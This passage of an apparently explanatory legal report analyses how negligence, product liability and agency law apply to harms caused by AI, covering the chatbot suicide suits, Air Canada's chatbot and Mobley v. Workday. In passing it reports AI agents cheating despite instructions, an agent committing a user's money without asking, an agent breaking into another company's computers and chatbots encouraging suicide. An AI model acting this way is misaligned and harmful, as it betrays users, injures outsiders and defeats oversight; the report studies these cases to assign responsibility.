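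Software makes the problem worse because it has few settled standards. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software developers because the standard of care is hard to identify. When only a few companies build the most advanced models, they largely determine what counts as normal practice.

Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but courts do not have to accept it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have brought them weather warnings, but most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out over a problem common to all major labs is therefore a weak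 defense to negligence. If every lab has identified the problem, it is also hard for OpenAI to argue that the problem was unknown.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety commitments can carry legal weight, since US courts ask what is reasonable, not only what is common. A lab that promises to run certain tests may help establish that a careful lab would run them. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, advises businesses to be careful how they talk about their commitment to best practices.

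Some scholars would hold AI developers to a professional standard of care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, wants to shift attention from AI systems to the people who design, test and maintain them. Courts already have a model for this in medical malpractice. But they usually judge doctors by what other doctors do, so a professional standard could give custom even more weight. It would help victims only if the profession's norms were demanding.

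The state of the art, meaning what was technically possible at the time, also limits what reasonable care requires. A court cannot blame a developer for failing to install a safeguard that nobody had invented, though it can blame a tug owner for not buying a radio that was on sale.

### When no known precaution would have worked

Some AI failures have no reliable fix. In tests by Phan and colleagues, for example, cheating persisted despite instructions not to cheat. A plaintiff who argues the developer should have trained a more honest agent may be unable to explain how.

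Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. This would spare victims much of the cost of proving what went wrong inside a company. Courts already allow similar inferences. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, for example, the pedestrian does not have to show which worker dropped it.

The inference of carelessness is weaker if even careful developers can't prevent the behavior. Barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody was careless. But all nine agents in Phan and colleagues' study cheated at least some of the time, so a single instance of cheating is weak evidence that the agent's developer took less care than others.

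A plaintiff can often avoid this difficulty by criticizing the access the company gave the agent. The approved list in the earlier example works even if the agent is no more honest. If no such restriction would work, the company can still delay or cancel the test. Rite Aid's settlement treated stopping as a precaution, and the SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

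The formula also applies to the cost of delay. Suppose that waiting three months would cost $3 million and give researchers time to eliminate the 2% risk. The company would not have to wait to avoid a $20 million loss, because the expected harm is $400,000. It would have to wait if the possible loss were $1 billion, because the expected harm would then be $20 million.

This reply has limits in court because judges and juries are much more used to deciding whether a company did something carefully than deciding that it should not have done it at all. Causation is also a problem if the company would have learned nothing during the delay. It would then have run the same test with the same agent three months later, and waiting would only have postponed the harm.

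### Agents whose autonomy shifts

Some scholars have recently argued that AI agents make this test harder to apply because control over a task can pass back and forth between the user and the system. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out that the law works fairly well when the user closely controls what a system produces, or when its developer can foresee how people will use it. An agent that adapts as it works can weaken both the user's control and the developer's foresight. Blame may then fall on the nearest human, even one who had little real control.

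Mukherjee and Chang would replace fault with strict liability or no-fault compensation in many such cases, but reduce liability for companies that can show good practice in testing, monitoring and oversight. Courts would still have to decide what good practice is, so much of the dispute about reasonable care would return. But the burden of proof about care would shift to the company from the victim, who bears it in negligence cases.

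Their argument is also less persuasive when a company controls the agent's surroundings. A developer may not know what an agent will try, but can decide which computers the agent can reach and when to shut it down. There is a separate dispute about how specifically the company must have foreseen the agent's behavior. Abungu (2026) proposes that courts recognize a duty by broad category and consider the detailed facts when deciding breach and causation.

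Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, keeps fault as the standard for many cases and tries to specify what a reasonable developer would build. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" would check its actions against the user's limits, be open about what it does not know, confirm its plans as it goes and keep a log. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

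Making the agent ask before committing its user's money would have prevented this at almost no cost, so the developer would probably fail Hand's test. But because the man lost only money, he might have no negligence claim against the developer unless courts also widened the duty of care, as Ramakrishnan proposes.

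## The view that whoever makes the product should pay: product and strict liability

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers compensate people injured by a defective product. Much of it is strict liability, so a company may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim does not have to be the buyer. If defective brakes cause a crash, an injured pedestrian can sue the carmaker, as an injured driver can.

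The modern American rule dates from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). A piece of wood had flown out of a home power tool and hit its user on the head, and the California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable. Justice Roger Traynor explained that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries, not the injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves" (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*).

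### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. Liability is strictest for these defects, because the maker is liable no matter how carefully it inspected the bottles.

A product has a design defect when its design makes every unit dangerous. Courts use two main tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The risk-utility test compares the design's dangers with its benefits, and usually requires proof that the company could feasibly have used a safer design. California lets plaintiffs rely on either test. If they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

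A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. Manufacturers generally have to warn only about dangers they knew of or could have discovered.

The word "strict" is misleading for much of this law, because the risk-utility test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, and a court would weigh much the same costs and risks under either. But in a product liability case the court judges the product rather than the company's conduct, so a developer can't win by showing that its engineers followed normal procedures. In California, the shift in the burden of proof also helps victims who can't find out what happened inside the company.

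### Whether a learned behavior can be a defect

If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, it is hard to call this a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model has the same weights and there is no blueprint for one copy to depart from. A plaintiff might argue that the developer's published rules for the model are the blueprint and that the chatbot broke them. But if every copy tends to break the rules, the problem looks more like a design defect.

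A design claim over harm caused by AI is hard to make because nobody designed the harmful behavior. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that AI may not fit the usual analysis, since no particular piece of programming produces a particular answer. A plaintiff who has to propose a safer design therefore can't point to a faulty line of code.

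She may not need to. A court can judge a drug by how patients respond to it, even if nobody fully understands how it works. Experts could likewise run a chatbot through thousands of simulated conversations, with and without a proposed safeguard, and count the dangerous answers. Developers also make many ordinary design choices around a model, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations, whether it checks users' ages and when it ends a conversation. Cases are harder when the bad behavior comes only from training and every known fix makes the model much less useful.

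The consumer expectations test does not require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the California cases, argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Most users know that chatbots make factual mistakes, but few would expect one to encourage a suicide. The test gives less guidance for an AI agent that does unfamiliar work, because the public may have no settled expectation of how a safe one would behave.

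A failure-to-warn claim works well for dangers that have already appeared but is weaker for behavior no one has seen before. The victim must also show that a warning would have changed what happened, which is easier for a parent who could have taken away a child's phone than for an adult who would probably have clicked past the warning.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American ruling on chatbots as products concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The company argued that its app was a service and that the suit would violate its users' right to receive speech.

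In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the suit to go ahead. She accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. In an earlier case, a mother had blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for her son's stabbing, and the court rejected her product claim because the harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit alleging that the app distracted a driver, who then hit the plaintiff.

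Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

Age checks are clearly part of the app rather than its words, but human mannerisms are harder to classify, because a chatbot seems human mainly through what it writes. A company could describe almost any complaint about a chatbot as one about its words, and a plaintiff could trace almost any harmful answer to a design choice. The ruling leaves this problem to later cases.

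The ruling is also only preliminary. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she decided only that they were enough for the case to continue. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow it but do not have to.

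### The ChatGPT cases in California

A much larger group of cases is now before a state court in San Francisco. In November 2025, the plaintiffs in several suits against OpenAI asked for one judge to manage the suits together. They allege that ChatGPT fostered psychological dependence through humanlike displays of empathy, "heightened sycophancy" (agreeing with users and reinforcing their emotions), and a memory that stored intimate details. They also allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn of the risks.

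The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted a request on February 3 to coordinate twelve cases. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and a bank that had brought another suit opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and it did not address whether any claim was sound. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one recent case, a father in Lebanon alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death in conversations with his 15-year-old son, who killed himself in April.

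OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. The court does not appear to have ruled on that by early December, and the proceeding's official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", is not a ruling on the question. Courts have split on the same question for social media. One California judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined platforms feature by feature, as The National Law Review notes. The feature-by-feature approach seems better suited to chatbots, since the same app can have a defective age check and also convey ideas.

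If OpenAI wins this argument, the families will lose their strict liability claims but can still try to prove negligence. In the California social media litigation, a state judge held that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim proceed. Losing strict liability would matter most to a family that can show ChatGPT was dangerous but cannot show that OpenAI's staff acted unreasonably.

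Some plaintiffs treat ChatGPT as a service rather than a product. In a suit filed in March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance blames the chatbot for the filings of someone who used it instead of a lawyer, and accuses OpenAI of the unlicensed practice of law. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, the complaint treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services. That makes sense for an insurer with a financial loss, because product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage.

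Suits on behalf of third parties raise a different problem, because another person's violence comes between the chatbot and the victim. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and her claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another federal case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to wait for the related state proceedings. The federal suit concerns the man's suicide, while the state suit concerns his mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg's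 order also did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

Congress could settle the issue by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. But according to Rinkerman, a victim suing over a bad design would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That would in effect be a negligence claim. A separate claim would cover products in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress convenes in January 2027.

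### Europe's new product liability law

American courts are still debating whether software is a product, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists it as one. The directive's introductory recitals include AI systems and software that people use over the internet, so a developer in OpenAI's position could not escape the directive by calling its chatbot a service. Information is still not a product, so a publisher is not strictly liable for a mistake in an e-book. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a software failure or merely bad information.

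Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for some kinds of loss.

| Harm | Within the directive? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot causes a user a psychological injury that doctors recognize | Yes |
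| An AI agent destroys a family's digital photos | Yes, because the data is not for professional use |
| An AI agent deletes a shop's customer records | No, because the data is for professional use |
| A credit model unfairly refuses a woman a loan | No, because discrimination and purely financial loss do not count by themselves |
| AI agents break into another company's computers | No, because only people can claim |

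Neither of the cases that opened this report would fit. Customers with unfairly low credit limits would have to use discrimination law, and a company in Hugging Face's position would need to bring a claim under national law.

#### Defects that appear through learning

Under the 1985 directive that the new law replaces, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. That defense could have protected the manufacturer of a system that learned its dangerous behavior later. The new directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. It removes the defense when the defect comes from software, including updates, under the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety.

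A recital adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behavior causes harm. This almost directly answers Matthias. The programmer of his Mars vehicle could argue that the vehicle formed its fatal judgment from experience after landing, but under this rule the manufacturer would still be liable, because the ability to form such judgments is part of the product.

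Manufacturers still have an important defense: they are not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defense in some cases. A developer might say that no existing test could have revealed what its model would do. A victim would reply that the defect was the lack of limits on an unpredictable system, which was easy to discover. If courts accept the developer's argument too readily, the law will be much less strict in the cases most specific to AI.

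#### Evidence and presumptions

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. Only the manufacturer has the training data, the logs and the test results. If the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective.

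The court must also presume a defect if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the overdose during ordinary use. If a defect is established and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when the evidence is available but nobody can explain it. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove her case, she only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the overdose. The court then presumes that point, and the company can try to rebut it. The company would no longer benefit from being unable to explain its model.

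#### When the rules take effect

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But a victim generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company, and might have to sue the state for the delay instead.

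The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) explains. Older AI systems may not stay under the old rules for long, because under the recitals a substantial modification, including one made through an update or continuous learning, counts as a new release.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

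The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for cases in which somebody was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let them presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care had influenced the AI's output, if the claimant proved the breach and the influence was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

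In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The loss matters most to people whom the product liability rules don't cover. A woman rejected by a biased credit model may have a claim under national or European discrimination law, but she can no longer expect the proposal's help in proving a fault-based claim against the bank. A company whose computers are damaged by an AI agent is in a similar position, as is anyone injured because a deployer used a sound product carelessly.

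The proposal would not have made any of these defendants strictly liable. It left each country to define fault and decide which losses to compensate, so a country that did not compensate purely financial loss would not have had to start. Its withdrawal leaves victims with the difficulty of proving a claim more than it leaves them without the right to bring one, though someone who cannot explain the output that harmed them may be no better off than if they had no right at all.

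### How much of a risky activity should companies undertake?

In negligence cases, courts examine how carefully a company does something, but rarely how often. As the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), a company that takes reasonable care does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding how much of the activity to undertake. Strict liability makes the company pay for every accident, which gives it a reason both to take care and to do less of the activity.

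In the earlier example of a company testing an AI agent, each test still has a 0.2% chance of a $20 million break-in even with an approved list of connections, so the expected harm is $40,000 per test. Suppose the company could run ten tests a year, of which seven would each earn it $100,000 after costs and three would each earn only $10,000. Under negligence it runs all ten, because it has taken reasonable care and so doesn't owe damages. Under strict liability it runs only the first seven, because the other three would earn $30,000 in total and it would have to pay for the $120,000 of expected harm they impose on outsiders.

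Under strict liability, a court also does not have to work out which precaution the company should have taken. The company, which knows much more about its system than the court does, makes that decision and pays for the resulting harm if it is wrong.

The argument is strongest when the victims are strangers. Customers who understand a product's risks can refuse to buy it or demand a lower price, but Hugging Face had no such choice about OpenAI's test. But Shavell also noted that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure to harm. A software company that knew an AI developer would always pay might spend less on security. Courts can partly correct this by reducing damages for careless victims.

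Product liability would be an awkward way to apply Shavell's reasoning to the July attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and had not supplied them to anyone. American law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Testing AI agents that can break into computers is uncommon, but a court might doubt that stolen data or disrupted software counts as physical harm.

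### Lost innovation and open-weight models

Critics fear that strict liability would stop useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes one possible outcome of the *Garcia* ruling, in which plaintiffs' lawyers overrun and extinguish the industry. That is an extreme prediction from a single preliminary ruling. A more careful version of the objection is that companies do not capture all the benefits of what they make, so a rule that charges them for all the harm can lead them to produce too little.

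In the example, suppose each of the last three tests also teaches other developers something worth $50,000. Each test then has a total benefit of $60,000 and an expected harm of $40,000, so it is worth running. Under strict liability, the company would still cancel these tests, because it earns $10,000 from each and expects to pay $40,000 in damages. Negligence gives the better result in this case. A government could instead keep strict liability, so that the victim is still compensated, and subsidize the research, but it would have to know which tests deserve the money.

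This objection is stronger for medical research or safety testing than for a companion chatbot. If a product earns less than the cost of the injuries it causes, and brings little benefit to anyone but its users and maker, liability is meant to stop it.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, have a more specific complaint. They often charge nothing, and they cannot see how people use the copies or recall them. A volunteer who gives a model away has no revenue to pay claims, whereas a company that sells access can raise its price to cover the claims it expects.

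The European directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim against the manufacturer but not against the software's developers. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer. These rules protect hobbyists quite well, but it is less clear how they apply to a large company that gives away its model weights to attract customers to its other services. Some open-weight licenses also impose restrictions that free software normally does not.

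A full exemption for open weights would be hard to justify on Shavell's reasoning. Since nobody can recall a published model, the decision to release it is the developer's last chance to limit the harm. A developer that pays nothing for later injuries has too little reason to consider them when it decides whether to publish. But holding it responsible for every later use would be excessive, especially if someone else deliberately removed the safeguards.

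### Harm too large for any company to pay

Strict liability can deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a disaster would cost far more than the company's assets and insurance, the company can ignore most of that cost. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI systems, plus punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. Courts would make the company pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, because it could not pay the full cost afterwards.

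Suppose a test has a 1% chance of a break-in costing $20 million and, separately, a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The company can pay at most $50 billion.

| | Expected cost per test |
|---|---|
| Harm from break-ins | $200,000 |
| Harm from a catastrophe | $10,000,000 |
| Part of the catastrophe that the company could pay for | $500,000 |
| Part that it could not pay for | $9,500,000 |

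Under ordinary strict liability, the company expects to pay $700,000 per test, although the expected harm is $10.2 million. To close the gap, a court would add punitive damages to each break-in:

$9.5 million ÷ 1% = $950 million

The company can afford that sum, and its expected payments now equal the expected harm. If a three-month delay would cost $3 million and remove both risks, the company would not wait under ordinary strict liability but would under Weil's rule.

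The award depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the probability is one in a million, the award falls to $95 million, and if it is one in 10,000, the award rises to $9.5 billion. Jurors would hear experts whose estimates differ by at least a factor of 100. Weil would reply that ignoring the risk amounts to setting its probability at zero. This is a fair point about deterrence, but a company could still owe billions of dollars more depending on which expert the jurors believed.

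Weil would set higher damages for a small accident only where the precautions that prevent it would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Without that link, a company might fix only the visible problem. A large award could also give it more reason to hide near misses.

American courts would need to change the law to adopt the proposal. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly blameworthy conduct, whereas Weil would allow them without such conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 47.5 times. Weil has some support, because the Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. But the Court has not approved an award based on a one-in-100,000 chance.

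The method also works only if a smaller accident happens first, a victim sues, and the company can still pay. Some dangerous systems may not cause a smaller accident first, and for those the threat of damages would have little effect on the company's decisions, however strict the liability.

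## The view that an AI's acts are the company's own

A court can treat the acts of a company's AI system as the company's own. Companies act only through people and machines, so the law already has rules for deciding whose acts count as theirs. A court can treat the AI as a tool, like a website or a cash register, or compare it to an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. A legislature can also bar defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

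### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that customers who had already traveled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and got no refund.

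In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

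Air Canada never explained its argument, which would also have excused the airline from responsibility for a human ticket clerk's mistakes. The decision is therefore little guide to how a court would rule on a better version of the autonomy defense.

Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless statement that someone reasonably relies on. The chatbot's error alone was therefore not enough to make the airline liable. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. A company might accept that its chatbot's words were its own and still win if it could prove that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly.

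Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development of older law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right for a chatbot that answers customers' questions. But calling an AI system a tool only establishes whose system it is, and many legal rules also depend on what someone knew.

### What a trading program "knew"

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. After a serious fault in Quoine's software, B2C2's program made trades at about 250 times the normal market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

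Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can release a party from a contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew. Software had made the contracts, so the judges had to decide what it would mean for B2C2 to know. They ruled for B2C2 by four to one. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge because an algorithm of this kind is bound by the parameters its programmer sets.

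Under the majority's test, Quoine had to show that B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and that the programmer acted to exploit that mistake. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. The Court of Appeal also considered what the programmer knew after that, up to the time the contract was made, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. A trader who discovers that a program is profiting from other people's mistakes, and leaves it running for that reason, therefore cannot rely on having been innocent when the program was written.

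The majority also held that the mistake was about how the platform operated, not about a term of the contracts. According to Asia Law Network, the ruling was that Quoine should have set limits to block trades at such extreme rates. Quoine was thus bound by what its system did, even though it had not wanted the result.

This approach works less well for a system that learns. The programs that taught themselves to keep prices high, for example, followed a strategy that no programmer had written. If a company knows only what its programmers know, it may know nothing about the most important thing its AI did. The court's longer period helps only if somebody later notices the behavior. *Algorithmic Contracts* reports that the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed a court to set a contract aside if a reasonable person would have found the mistake obvious. That test is easier to apply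 to a learning system because it does not require finding a person who had the relevant thought.

### A software vendor as an employer's legal agent

The leading American case is about whether a software vendor can be the legal agent of its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to process applications. Every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

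Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal laws against job discrimination did not apply to it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let much of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), continue. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that this covers an outside company to which employers delegate one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. She dismissed Mobley's separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself.

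Lin contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet maker. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin saw no reason to treat this differently from a person reading résumés in an office, because courts consider which function the employer delegated, not how the legal agent performs it.

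At the hearing, Judge Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin reasoned that unless the vendor is liable as a legal agent, nobody would be.

But she dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. He had argued that Workday knew about its software's discriminatory effects, and Lin held that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed the disparate impact claims, which do not require intent, to proceed.

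The ruling makes Workday the employers' legal agent but does not make the software anyone's agent. Its treatment of control is puzzling. An earlier case had protected individual supervisors from liability, and Lin distinguished it partly on the ground that employers did not tightly control Workday. Yet under the ordinary American definition, a legal agent acts subject to the principal's control.

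Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer that cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules can still turn features off, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. This is a persuasive account of who is a legal agent. Some federal courts require considerably more control before they treat a legal agent as an employee, for whose acts the principal is vicariously liable. Mobley does not need to prove that much control, because the statutes already apply to legal agents directly.

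Chang would decide harder cases by how much weight recruiters give the vendor's output. The vendor is a legal agent if recruiters almost never overrule its recommendations, because each recommendation is then effectively a decision, but not if they treat a recommendation as one consideration among several. A developer that only publishes a model for employers to run themselves would also fall outside the rule, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

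### The 2025 certification and the 2026 rulings

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the suit. Workday argued that it did not recommend anyone, that employers used its features differently, and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin answered in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) that the main question was whether the software put older applicants at a disadvantage, and that the same evidence could answer it for everyone. Workday had told the court that one of its tools rated how well applicants' skills matched a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin found these ratings hard to distinguish from recommendations.

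This was a lenient test. At the preliminary stage, a court mostly asks whether the allegations are plausible, and meeting the test only means that potential members receive notice of the suit. Workday could ask Lin to break up the group after the parties had exchanged evidence.

On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Workday said that its opponents' reading relied on deference to the EEOC, which courts no longer owe after *Loper Bright*. Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Lin dismissed the California claims of applicants who lived outside the state, and one plaintiff's claim that the software had detected her cancer and asthma, but allowed the plaintiffs to refile with added facts.

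The plaintiffs revised their complaint to allege that Workday had designed and run the screening from its headquarters in California, and on June 22 Judge Lin let both sets of claims proceed. Workday argued that it could be liable under California's employment discrimination law only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed, because a legal agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. She struck out a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

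The June ruling matters for unintended harm because, if a vendor's liability depended on its customers', an applicant might have to prove a separate case against each employer before the company whose software they all used could be held liable. Lin was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

### Workday's motion to break up the group

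More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to decertify that group and opposed the plaintiffs' separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Lin decertifies the group, its members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), which few of them could probably afford.

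According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of these applicants. It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that employers' recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

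The plaintiffs argue for staying together on the same grounds Lin accepted in 2025. They say they all had to compete under the same kind of AI screening, whatever their qualifications, and that the question of whether it disadvantages people over 40 has one answer for the whole group. Mobley supported this with statements from four other applicants who had each applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and failed almost every time. All four reported automated rejections for jobs whose requirements they met.

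Workday points out that in the plaintiffs' statements, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If rejection rates for older applicants were the same in both groups, the software would be an unlikely cause. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so these reports are weak evidence that the rates were the same. A useful test would compare outcomes for older and younger applicants at the same employers with a feature on and off.

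The missing ages make such a test difficult but perhaps not impossible, since graduation year is a reasonable substitute. Workday's own bias tests might also help. But according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge held in May that attorney-client privilege protects the data because lawyers had selected it and used the results.

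Chang's test could make the plaintiffs' case harder. If a vendor is a legal agent only where recruiters effectively follow its recommendations, a court may need evidence about recruiters at every employer. That is close to Workday's argument that a court can judge the issue only job by job. Lin avoided this problem in 2025 by considering what the software does to applicants and leaving aside how much weight each employer gives it. She may look at that more critically now that there is evidence.

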